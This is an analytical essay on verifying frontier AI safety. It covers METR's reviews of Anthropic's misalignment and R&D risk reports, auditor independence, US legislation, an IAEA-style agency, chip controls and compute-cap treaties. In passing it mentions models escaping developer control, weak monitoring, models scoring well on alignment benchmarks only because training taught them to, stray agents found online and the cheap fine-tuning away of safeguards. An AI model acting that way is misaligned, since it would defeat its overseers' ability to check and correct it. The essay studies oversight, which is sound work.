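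Much of the technology for this is immature, and the task is very hard. An auditor can show that a company trained a certain model using good records of the training, but showing that it trained nothing else requires accounting for all of its computers, including any it never mentioned. The late-2027 estimate looks optimistic, given that the most ambitious arrangement of 2026, METR's team inside Anthropic, began only in October and has six people.

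### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR tried out some of this work in February and March 2026, in a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes the pilot, which examined whether AI agents used inside these companies might start operating outside the companies' control. The later reviews of Anthropic show more clearly what an outside assessor can and can't establish.

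On August 14, Anthropic published its *Risk Report* (2026), which assessed its models as of July 15. The assessment covered Mythos 5 and an unreleased internal model called Model 2. It rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning models pursuing aims their developer did not intend, as "low", up from "very low" in February. The *Risk Report* supports this rating with a chain of eight claims. The first is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, which would let them do harm without anyone noticing. Later claims are that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably stop much of the harm if it existed.

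METR's review of this assessment came out on October 20. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the internal version of Anthropic's report, which included passages the public could not read. They did no testing of their own for the review, which they describe as "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had the right to redact or veto the review but did neither. METR says the company's feedback changed some wording but none of the conclusions.

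The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited enough that they probably could not have caused a catastrophe even if they had been inclined to. The reviewers gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. Limited capability is a good reason to feel safe about the models of July 2026, but it gets weaker as models become more capable.

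Jurkovic and colleagues also called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples withheld from the public version made them think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. This is probably the best argument for letting outsiders read internal documents, because someone with only the public report would have judged the monitoring too favourably and had no way to know.

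The review doesn't fit neatly into the assurance levels because the reviewers had an unredacted safety argument, which belongs to AAL-2, but did none of the testing expected at AAL-1. They could say whether Anthropic's evidence supported its conclusion, but couldn't check whether the evidence was accurate.

METR's next assessment, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), was published on November 5 and covered AI speeding up AI research. This time the reviewers could use extensive internal data as well as the private version of the report. METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold.

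METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the reviewers had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing information that could speed up other AI developers. METR could still state its main conclusions about risk and list the important kinds of evidence it could not discuss. But METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers have to trust that it chose the right one.

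Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, had warned about this kind of dependence in September. Cotra thinks outside evaluators are valuable but worries that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" implies more than the science can yet support. Nobody has a settled way to measure whether a powerful AI system might try to escape human control. A model may score well on an alignment benchmark only because training taught it to do well on that benchmark. If experts have to develop the standards as they go, they need to see and debate the evidence.

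Brundage and colleagues start from the opposite problem, that many safety details should stay confidential. Someone trustworthy therefore has to read them on everyone else's behalf, as accountants do with a company's books. The comparison is a bit generous to AI auditing, because accountants largely agree on what correct books look like and AI auditors have no comparable standard. Confidential audits seem reasonable for testing hacking ability, where evaluators can at least score success and failure, but Cotra has the better argument for now on loss of control.

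The reviews were also slow. METR's October review appeared 97 days after the date it concerned, and its November review appeared after 113 days. Brundage and colleagues want audit findings to lapse automatically when a company changes something important. A standing team inside the company could in principle keep the findings up to date.

### Who pays, who grants access and who may publish

Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, launched the nonprofit AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) in January 2026 to promote outside auditing of AI companies. Brundage's *The Launch of AVERI* describes the institute as a think tank trying to make such auditing "effective and universal". AVERI accepts API credits, which pay for the use of models, from frontier developers but takes no cash from them, according to TBPN Digest's *Miles Brundage launches AVERI, an independent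 AI auditing institute* (2026).

At its launch, AVERI had raised $7.5 million of the $13 million it wanted, enough for 14 staff over two years. Its donors include Halcyon Futures, Fathom, Coefficient Giving and the AI Underwriting Company, according to *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*. An insurance business benefits from more audits because they help it price risk, but it has no obvious interest in lenient ones. *Frontier AI Auditing* also has several co-authors who work for organisations that assess AI systems, including METR and Apollo Research, and who would benefit if demand grew.

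AVERI's rule is harder for an auditor to follow when each audit costs a million dollars. Brundage and colleagues require funding from outside the audited company only at AAL-3 and above. At lower levels, they rely on disclosure of financial ties, standard contract terms that stop companies from shopping around for a friendly auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between auditors and AI companies.

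An evaluator who takes no money from a developer still needs the developer to grant access. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised "ongoing, employee-like access" to a team of outside evaluators, and compared them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that METR's team had started. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture. It says evaluators should hold no equity in the developer they assess.

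Anthropic gave six METR employees desks and company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reported that they can publish their conclusions without a veto. This improves on the terms of the October review. But Anthropic kept the right to redact sensitive information, and used it heavily in November.

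In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argued in September that it was not, because METR was too small, too close to Anthropic socially and had no power that Anthropic could not revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Accountants face a stricter standard, since living with or dating someone at the audited company would normally disqualify them.

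Gyges is right that METR lacks the power of a bank supervisor, since Anthropic could end this arrangement and a bank can't dismiss its supervisors. The charge that METR is too friendly looks weaker after two reviews in which it told Anthropic that its evidence was inadequate and that its threshold may have been crossed. Neither review put a product launch at risk, though, which would be the hardest test of the relationship.

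Giving evaluators access also gives spies and thieves a new way to reach AI companies' secrets. In August, METR (2026) disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its API keys in March and used a substantial amount of credit. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through an endpoint that METR had accidentally exposed. METR believes no sensitive information was taken in either incident, but it treated both as near-misses and spent more on security. A small nonprofit that holds secrets from several leading AI companies would be an attractive target for a foreign intelligence service.

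Auditors also depend on employees who will talk to them, which is why a dispute at OpenAI drew attention. On October 9 the company announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, 2026) reports both accounts. OpenAI said an investigation had found violations of its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The three dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and said that talking to METR was the job.

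Without the investigation's evidence, outsiders can't tell who is right. A company needs rules about what its staff may pass on, even to an evaluator it has invited. But if employees don't know what the rules allow, many will say as little as possible, and the three wrote that they feared the company's messages about the firings had discouraged open disagreement. Staff interviews are a large part of the difference between AAL-1 and AAL-2, and they are much less useful if the people interviewed fear for their jobs.

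### Licensed, unlicensed and embedded evaluators

All of these arrangements depend on companies' consent, and Congress is considering whether to make outside evaluation compulsory. The main House bill is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July. It grew out of a June discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which the Institute for Law and AI discusses. That draft already required independent safety audits and incident reporting, and included whistleblower protections, according to Semafor's *Washington weighs new bipartisan AI proposal*.

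The FRONTIER Act and a draft bill that Anthropic has been circulating, which Politico published on October 16, would both require outside evaluators to assess AI companies' models and practices for catastrophic risk. According to Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, the big difference is that the FRONTIER Act would set standards and licensing requirements for evaluators, while Anthropic's draft would let them certify themselves. Under Anthropic's draft, the Commerce Department would register evaluators but could never set standards for them.

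*Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the draft would let a developer pay its evaluator as long as the payment did not depend on the result. An evaluator who found an imminent risk would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI predicts that unlicensed auditors would compete to offer the least demanding checks at the lowest price. Bullock is probably right, since the developer chooses and pays the evaluator and bears the consequences of the findings.

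Cotra's argument also makes licensing difficult, because a licensing body has to decide what competent work looks like, and nobody knows that yet for loss of control. If it wrote today's methods into the rules, it might lock in bad ones. Brundage and colleagues suggest a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees the accountants of companies listed in the United States. The government would approve the nonprofit's standards, and the nonprofit could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. It could presumably update its rules faster than Congress can amend a law.

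The two bills also differ on what happens after a bad finding. Under Anthropic's draft, the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal court to block a model. It would need to show that a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The court would owe no deference to the department or the evaluators, and would have to weigh the harm of blocking the model. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objects that the draft does not tell the court to weigh the harm of leaving the model available.

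Anthropic has some reason to want a judge involved, because in June the government used export controls with no published criteria to take two of its models offline. Even so, the draft sets a very high bar for blocking. METR's October review found that the risk was probably low but that the evidence for this was poor. Under the draft, that finding would give the Commerce Department no grounds to block anything. Evaluators will probably reach conclusions like METR's much more often than they discover an imminent catastrophe.

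The draft is also hard to reconcile with what Anthropic requested a few months earlier. Quartz (2026) reported that in June the company called for mandatory independent testing of models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, and for legal authority to block or delay dangerous releases. After the leak, Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, said that the wording on overriding state laws was "not precise enough" and would change. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a statement in which Cimino added that the draft left out some things Anthropic wanted. Some ideas in Amodei's September essay, which contains the promise about embedded evaluators, were so new that the company was still working out whether they could become law.

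Embedding is compatible with either bill. A law could use licences to determine who may do the work and require embedding to determine how much they can see. That would come close to the bank supervision in Amodei's comparison. It would also answer Gyges's complaint about power, because a developer could no longer end the arrangement at will.

States may act before Congress. A proposal in the Massachusetts Senate would require large developers to hire independent evaluators every four months, and has put Anthropic at odds with other big technology companies, according to The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill*. Anthropic's draft would override some state laws on third-party evaluation, and might well override a law like this one.

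US Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune, the majority leader, have been preparing a separate bill. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) cites sources who said it was the only one with a chance before 2027. Disagreements with Anthropic have since put it on hold, according to Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar were close to proposing a bill*, which relays Punchbowl's reporting.

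### Whether a foreign government could rely on a private audit

Allied governments could probably rely on private audits for some purposes. A British ministry deciding whether to buy an American model could learn a lot from an AAL-2 audit, much as foreign investors rely on American accountants. If the audit turned out to be wrong, the ministry could switch to another supplier.

A rival government deciding whether to limit its own AI programme has much more to lose. If METR reported that an American developer had kept to an agreed limit on training, officials in Beijing would be reading a summary by an American nonprofit, based on evidence that the developer had selected and could redact. Officials in Washington would have the same problem with a Chinese auditor's report on a Chinese company.

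Brundage and colleagues don't expect private firms to solve this alone. They say a very sceptical party would not rely even on an AAL-3 audit when the stakes were very high. At AAL-4, they think governments would probably have to take part to make the results legitimate and to enforce them. Governments also hold national security information that the auditors would need. The audit teams might have to include people from several countries.

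Each government could, for example, appoint a team it trusts, and the developer would give both teams access. But in November, Anthropic withheld evidence from the public because it might speed up other developers, and a Chinese team with full access would see that evidence and more. The US government would be at least as reluctant as the company to allow this. Methods that confirm a few facts about chips and computing power without exposing the models may partly solve this problem.

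## An international AI agency modelled on the nuclear inspectorate

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) recruits its nuclear inspectors from many countries, and they answer to no single government, so rival governments have more reason to trust them than to trust a private American auditor. In 2023 several academics, AI companies and public figures, including the UN Secretary-General, proposed a similar agency for AI, usually called an "IAEA for AI".

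### How nuclear safeguards work

The IAEA opened in 1957, but most of its inspection work comes from the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, a bargain between two groups of countries. The five that had already tested nuclear weapons (the United States, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom, France and China) could keep them, but promised to pursue disarmament and not to help others get them. Every other member promised never to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept safeguards on all its nuclear material. In return, these members kept the right to nuclear power and other peaceful uses, and countries that had the technology promised to help them. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving.

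Safeguards start with paperwork. A state declares its nuclear material, and each facility counts and measures what it holds. According to Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, the resulting inventory has to list the type, quantity, location and physical form of all the material, along with any changes since the last report. Inspectors then check whether the books balance:

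material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

If a plant starts the year with 100 kilograms of plutonium, receives 40 and ships 30, it should have 110 left. If inspectors measure only 109, someone may have taken a kilogram, but the scales may also be slightly off, or some plutonium may be stuck in the pipes.

Inspectors therefore need to know how large a loss would matter. The IAEA uses a "significant quantity", roughly the amount from which a state might be able to make one nuclear bomb, allowing for material lost in manufacture. It also sets goals for how soon inspectors should detect such a loss, based on how long a state would need to turn the material into weapon parts.

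| Material | Significant quantity | Goal for detecting a loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | 1 month |
| Plutonium in spent reactor fuel | 8 kg | 3 months |
| Fresh highly enriched uranium (20% uranium-235 or more) | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 1 month |
| Low-enriched uranium (under 20%) | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 1 year |

These goals don't guarantee a useful warning. The IAEA estimates that a state could turn plutonium metal into weapon components in seven to ten days, so an inspector who met the one-month goal might still be too late. Measurement error is another problem at large plants. If a plant processes eight tonnes of plutonium a year and measures it to within one per cent, its operators can't confidently account for 80 kilograms, which is ten significant quantities. Inspectors therefore also rely on seals, cameras and samples.

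IAEA inspectors at first concentrated on the sites that states had declared. Iraq, a member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, ran a secret nuclear weapons programme that inspectors uncovered only after the 1991 Gulf War. In 1997 the IAEA responded with a model agreement called the Additional Protocol. States are free to refuse it, but those that accept must report much more, including some of their research and their manufacture of enrichment equipment. They must also let inspectors visit more places, usually with 24 hours' notice, and wipe surfaces there to test for particles of uranium or plutonium.

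The IAEA reviews each country about once a year. According to Krawec, its analysts compare three streams of information: what the state reports, what inspectors collect, and everything else, such as news reports or tips from other governments. A state that wants to cheat therefore has to keep its lies consistent across all three. Krawec considers this cross-checking the main reason the system works.

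Governments decide what happens after inspectors find a violation. Wasil (2024) points out in *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?* that the IAEA cannot punish a state but can report it to the UN Security Council. Wasil's main example is Iran, which started a secret nuclear programme around the turn of the century. Whistleblowers exposed it, inspectors confirmed the violation, and the Security Council imposed sanctions. Iran later accepted limits and extensive inspections in a deal that took effect in 2016, but the United States withdrew two years later. In June 2025 the IAEA's board again found Iran in breach of its obligations, and Israel started bombing Iranian nuclear sites the next day.

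The inspectors did their job reasonably well. But the first warning about the secret programme came from outside the inspection system, and the biggest later changes came from decisions by the American, Iranian and Israeli governments.

### Which tools would carry over to AI

Krawec goes through 24 of the IAEA's tools, looks for an equivalent of each in model development and in compute, and assesses how hard the equivalent would be technically, institutionally and politically, and how soon it could start. Krawec takes no side on whether the world should create an IAEA for AI.

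The IAEA's database of public information is the tool that transfers most easily to AI. Software searches the web for keywords related to nuclear technology, collects news, company announcements, scientific papers and social media posts, and tags each item by country and facility. Another program ranks the items by relevance. Analysts then spend five minutes to an hour a day confirming or discarding entries for the countries they cover. An AI version could track model releases, patents, research collaborations and chip shipments. Krawec considers it highly feasible because researchers could build it without permission from any government or company.

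The AI version, a public database, would probably be worth building, since it would cost little and public traces can reveal a lot. For example, Transluce found signs of OpenAI's stray agents on the open web. But the database would not have revealed that Anthropic's bioweapon filters were off for its contractors, because nobody outside the company knew until it disclosed this.

Krawec gives a medium rating to voluntary reporting. States can give the IAEA more information than their agreements require, such as details of their trade in uranium ore concentrate, and can report monthly instead of yearly. AI developers already do something similar when they publish system cards, which describe a new model's abilities, risks and test results. Krawec suggests adding incident reports, specific results of red-teaming and announcements of outside audits.

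Voluntary reporting would need more adaptation for AI than the medium rating implies. Voluntary reports to the IAEA supplement compulsory ones, and analysts can compare them with what inspectors find. Most reports from AI developers would have no compulsory reports or inspections to be checked against, so a company could leave out embarrassing information and outsiders would struggle to notice.

The inventory listing gets a low rating. Its AI equivalent would be a confidential list of all the hardware in a data centre: chips, servers, memory, networking equipment and cooling systems. This should be technically easier than measuring plutonium, which can get stuck in pipes, because chips are separate objects. But it would require a body with the authority to demand the list, and none exists.

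Inspectors would also learn less from an accurate list of chips than from an accurate list of plutonium. If all of a country's plutonium is where it should be, none of it is in a bomb, but chips can be used to train a forbidden model without leaving their data centre. An AI inspectorate would need records of what the chips had done, which the proposals for checking a US–China agreement on computing power are meant to provide.

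Other parts of the nuclear system transfer less well to AI. There is no equivalent of the swab test, because training a model leaves no particles to collect. Krawec suggests research into satellite and thermal images of data centres, which could reveal that a building uses a lot of power, though not what it computes. An AI agency could easily be given the power to refer violations to the Security Council, but the United States and China can both veto the council's decisions, so it could never punish either of the two leading AI powers against its will. Wasil describes a similar failure in 2021, when Syria had broken the Chemical Weapons Convention but Russia's support protected it from stricter measures.

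### Belfield's four institutions

Haydn Belfield of the University of Cambridge has set out the most developed plan for applying the nuclear system to AI. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes four institutions that would each grow in stages over years or decades.

The starting point is domestic regulation. A company would have to notify its government before any training run above a compute threshold, initially 10²⁶ operations. Over time the government could also require a risk assessment before the run, and eventually government approval to start it. Regulators would also set security standards, audit large data centres and use independent tests to decide whether a potentially dangerous model could go on sale.

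An International AI Agency would then bring these national rules into line with each other and check that countries enforced them. Like the IAEA, it would have a dual mandate, to spread the benefits of the technology as well as to control it. Poorer countries could get help with skills and computing infrastructure, which gives them a reason to join. Belfield expects monitoring to begin gently, for example by checking that companies have published the safety policies they promised. Inspectors would visit data centres only in the last stage. They might examine randomly chosen chips for tampering and leave everything else alone, to protect trade secrets. (A similar fear of losing trade secrets led the American pharmaceutical industry to oppose inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention.)

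Belfield proposes a Secure Chips Agreement to give the agency some force. It copies Article III of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which members may export nuclear material and equipment to states without nuclear weapons only if safeguards apply. Members of the chips agreement would refuse to sell large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to any country that the agency had not found compliant. The first step would be a registry of who owns which chips. Belfield thinks reports from Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta would be enough to start one.

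Finally, the United States, its allies and the leading Western companies would set up a joint project to train frontier models. Belfield models this on the F-35 fighter programme, in which allies share the cost and the US government makes most of the decisions. Belfield compares the joint project with a purely private one and a purely national one on seven criteria. The joint project ranks first on legitimacy, safety, avoiding hostility, keeping the peace and resistance to misuse, second on security, and last on feasibility. These rankings are Belfield's own judgements, and several are easy to dispute. For example, a rival government might feel almost as threatened by a joint project as by a national one.

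The four institutions depend heavily on one another. The agency needs countries to have domestic rules that it can harmonise, and the chips agreement relies on the agency's findings to determine who may buy chips. Without the chips agreement, a country could ignore the agency with few consequences. The joint project, overseen by the agency, could eventually become the main or only buyer of the best chips and absorb its competitors.

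Access to chips is the main reward for taking part in any of the four institutions. Belfield explicitly assumes that the best models will keep needing enormous amounts of compute, and accepts that the case for all four would be much weaker if better algorithms or training spread across many sites changed that.

The plan dates from September 2024, and American policy has since moved away from it. President Biden's executive order, which Belfield counted as the beginning of domestic regulation, is no longer in force, and Executive Order 14409 left testing voluntary. The United States, which has the most frontier developers, therefore lacks domestic regulation, the institution on which the plan's other three depend. Belfield also hoped that the international network of testing institutes would grow into the agency, but the network still has no inspectors.

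In December 2025 the US State Department launched Pax Silica, a non-binding initiative on supply chains for semiconductors, AI and rare earths. It had 24 signatories by the end of June 2026, according to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026). The State Department plans to fund a platform that would record where shipments come from, starting with a pilot in Panama's ports. This could provide some of the data for a chip registry. But its purpose is to move goods faster, and no country has to pass a safety inspection to take part.

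Since the June export controls on Anthropic's models, allies may also be less keen on Belfield's plan than they would have been in 2024, because a US-led chips agreement would give Washington another way to cut them off. But the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan control essential steps in making the chips, so in a formal agreement they could demand a say they did not have in June.

Belfield expects the agency to start without China, because of general hostility, Chinese anger about export controls and Western fears of espionage. This is a big departure from the nuclear model, since the Soviet Union was a founding member of the IAEA. An agency of American allies could assure its members that none of them was cutting corners, but could tell them very little about China. Belfield replies that the agreement, unlike the current export controls, would at least offer China a way to regain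 access to chips if it could give verifiable assurances.

### How far chips resemble uranium

The best argument for the analogy is that making a frontier model requires a scarce physical input. Belfield counts between 6 and 59 manufacturers for each of the dual-use goods that nuclear suppliers control, but only one to three for many steps in the AI supply chain. Roughly one in 400,000 chips is a state-of-the-art AI chip, so controls on these chips would not affect ordinary electronics.

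Chips are also harder to hoard than plutonium. Stolen plutonium stays usable for thousands of years, but a stolen chip falls behind the frontier within a few years, so a government that lost its chip supply would feel the effects fairly soon.

Chips are easier to hide than nuclear material because they emit no radiation. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips in about seven months. At roughly $30,000 each, that is more than 5,000 chips. The US Justice Department had broken up the network by December 2025.

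An H100 has a theoretical peak of about 10¹⁵ operations a second and achieves perhaps 40 per cent of that in a real training run. Reaching Belfield's initial threshold of 10²⁶ operations would take about 2.9 million chip-days, or around 19 months on the 5,000 smuggled chips. The same chips could reach 10²⁵ operations, the level at which EU law presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk, in about two months. A large company with 100,000 chips could reach 10²⁶ in a month. An inspector who came once a year could easily miss the whole run, and newer chips shorten these times further.

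The calculation also shows why AI has no real equivalent of the significant quantity. Eight kilograms of plutonium is as dangerous today as it was in 1968, but no one knows how many operations make a model dangerous, and the number falls as algorithms improve. Belfield wants the threshold to rise over time so that it covers only the few largest models. This would keep the burden on industry low but exempt models that had been worrying enough to test a year or two earlier. Proposals to limit training face the same problem.

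The biggest difference from nuclear material comes after training, when the finished model is a file and anyone who has it can copy and send it. Gomes notes that by 2025 the website Hugging Face hosted more than two million public models, and that people could run many models on ordinary computers. Gomes also describes an experiment in which researchers removed a model's safeguards with ten training examples, at a cost of less than 20 cents, which an inspector counting chips would not notice.

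Physical controls can therefore work only before a developer releases a model or someone steals it. They are still useful, because the most capable models start out in a few large data centres and their owners usually keep the weights private. This limit makes computer security much more important than in the nuclear case. When Belfield wrote, no AI company had security likely to stop a criminal syndicate, let alone a hostile state.

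Civilian use also makes AI chips harder to police than nuclear material. Nuclear technology has peaceful uses too, but undeclared highly enriched uranium is suspicious anywhere, while a warehouse full of AI chips might be serving a bank, a hospital or a video game. Inspectors would need to look at what the chips were doing, and legitimate users would have good commercial reasons to refuse.

The IAEA mostly inspects countries that don't have nuclear weapons. The five recognised nuclear powers choose which of their facilities to open to it. An AI agency with the same arrangement would be almost pointless. According to a UN panel's figures, which Tanner and colleagues report, the United States has about 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China about 15 per cent. If those two exempted themselves, inspectors would have access to only about a tenth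 of that computing power. They might stop a smaller country from catching up, but they could not reassure the United States and China about each other.

### Who uses the analogy and who objects

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Some study the 1940s, when scientists and officials first tried to control nuclear technology. Others borrow from Cold War strategy. For example, *Superintelligence Strategy*, by Schmidt, Wang and Hendrycks, adapts mutual assured destruction to AI. A third group proposes international institutions, often modelled on the IAEA, and a newer group examines how regulators keep nuclear power plants safe.

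Critics of this model argue that AI is a general-purpose technology, while nuclear weapons are one kind of weapon. They say that software is harder to monitor than nuclear material, and that private companies lead AI development, which moves faster than any treaty organisation. They also point out that governments agreed about the danger of nuclear weapons after Hiroshima, and that nothing comparable has happened with AI.

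Belfield expects independent evaluations to produce the evidence that would settle the disagreement over how dangerous the models are. That evidence has been slow to arrive, and verdicts as mixed as METR's on Anthropic are unlikely to unite governments behind an inspectorate.

Belfield responds to the complaint that software is intangible by arguing that training is very physical. By 2030 a single run might need five gigawatts of power, as much as a city of a million people. Hatz cites a similar argument by Mauricio Baker, who studied nuclear arms control and concluded that checking AI agreements could become about as manageable as the nuclear checks that worked, if the agreements focus on hardware and governments develop the methods in advance. These arguments address the complaint well for large training runs but poorly for copied models.

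Some critics also say that the IAEA has failed. Belfield replies that most assessments are favourable and that 178 of the UN's 193 members belong to the agency. Membership is weak evidence of success, since Iran belongs too. The small number of countries that have built nuclear weapons since 1968 is stronger evidence, although alliances and fear of retaliation must explain some of that.

The objection about speed is the hardest to answer. The IAEA was more than a decade old when it settled the standard agreement for its inspections under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Belfield mentions this to show that institutions can grow step by step. But an AI agency that opened in 2027 and took as long would not have its inspection rules until around 2040.

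Hatz defends the analogy on different grounds, arguing that nuclear history can be useful even where the technologies differ because it offers concepts, warnings about what fails, and evidence that governments have seriously considered radical ideas. One warning comes from the Baruch Plan of 1946, under which an international body would have controlled all dangerous nuclear activities. The Soviet Union rejected it, apparently because it looked like a way to lock in American dominance. China could object to a chips agreement run by American allies for much the same reason.

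This seems right as a defence of studying nuclear history, but it does not show that an AI inspectorate would work. Hatz also included only works that draw lessons from the nuclear case, and left out those that discussed the analogy without engaging closely with it. The 43 works are therefore not a measure of how popular the analogy is among researchers.

### Who would host an agency

The United Nations is the obvious candidate, and it gained two AI bodies in 2026. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance first met in Geneva on July 6 and 7, and all 193 member states were invited, along with companies and researchers. The 40-member Independent International Scientific Panel presented its first report there. Its co-chairs, Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa, declined to make policy recommendations, saying that this would politicise the evidence.

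Neither the panel nor the dialogue inspects anything. The panel's mandate lasts three years, but Tanner and colleagues report that the dialogue is currently authorised to meet only once more, in New York in May 2027. In the consultations beforehand, governments put capacity-building first, meaning help for countries to develop and use AI themselves, while most other groups put safety first. Governments with that priority will probably be slow to fund inspectors.

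China has meanwhile created its own organisation, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Premier Li Qiang proposed it in July 2025, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on July 16, 2026. *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026) lists Russia, Brazil, Serbia, Cuba and Venezuela among the founders. Eight more countries, including Iran, Vietnam and Georgia, signed on July 30 and 31, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). The United States, the EU's member states, Britain, Japan and India are not among the 37 signatories.

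*Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organisation that promotes cooperation and global governance and steers AI in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction". Xi Jinping presented it as an answer to the Global South, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing and told the conference the next day that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies".

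WAICO has a Council to make decisions and a Secretariat to carry them out. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* lists WAICO's priorities as building up members' AI capacity, matching the supply of AI technology with demand, and supporting the UN's work. WAICO was still settling its leadership after the eight additional countries had signed. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026) also lists harmonising technical standards and supporting open-source software among WAICO's functions.

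None of these descriptions mentions inspections, compulsory declarations or any procedure for a member that breaks the rules. WAICO resembles the IAEA in its role of spreading technology, but not in checking how countries use it. The lack of inspections isn't surprising, because WAICO's founding principles stress national sovereignty, and most of its members have little advanced AI to inspect and more to gain from cheap models and training.

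WAICO could still take on a safeguards role later. Jianyun Huang, a legal scholar at Sun Yat-sen University, argues in Völkerrechtsblog's *Should AI Be Organized?* (2026) that it should copy the IAEA's treaty-based safeguards, starting with a general convention and adding stricter protocols as members agree to them. This gradual approach worked for the IAEA, which added the Additional Protocol forty years after it opened.

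But WAICO would need members that its rivals trust, and so far few countries belong to both camps. Kenya is a member of both WAICO and the international testing network. Kazakhstan joined WAICO a few weeks after it joined Pax Silica. Countries like these might pass ideas about testing and standards between the groups, although neither of the two has much influence over Washington or Beijing.

Huang would also restrict WAICO to civilian AI and leave military uses to separate treaties. That would make it easier for governments to accept, but inspectors could not visit military data centres, which are probably the sites a rival would most want inspected.

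## Treaties that would limit the training of advanced AI

Inspectors need a rule to check, and in most proposals for an AI treaty that rule limits how much computation a developer may use to train a model. An early draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023), borrowed from the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties and proposed a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development. Its restrictions would have begun at 10²¹ operations, which sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips could perform in less than a day.

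One proposal from 2025 would allow large training runs if government testers judged the risk acceptable, while another from the same year would ban them, possibly for decades.

### The conditional AI safety treaty

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews the proposals made since 2023 and combines parts of them into a "conditional AI safety treaty". Anyone training a model above a compute threshold would have to convince an AI safety institute that the model did not pose an unacceptable risk. The treaty would ideally cover military AI, which Huang would keep out of WAICO's remit. It would work only if both the United States and China joined.

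Testing would begin during training, at intervals approved by the institutes. Government testers would see at least some of the model's inner workings as well as its answers. Accredited private firms would separately audit the developer's information security, its procedures for managing risk and whether its staff put safety first. Cloud companies would have to identify their customers and report how much compute each used, so a developer could not avoid the rules by renting chips.

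An institute could also ask for a safety case, a structured argument that the risks stay below a set level. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's level for new reactors is a less than one in 10,000 chance of core damage per year. Nobody has a reliable way to calculate a comparable number for an AI model.

If the institutes judged the risk unacceptable, member governments would have to pause development. The proposal's summary gives the institutes "authority to pause development", but the detailed provisions make governments responsible for enforcement and list no penalty for a government that refuses. Scholefield and colleagues rely more on inducements, especially trade and a share of AI's benefits. They discuss a scheme by Robert Trager and others in which countries that meet international standards restrict trade in AI products with countries that don't.

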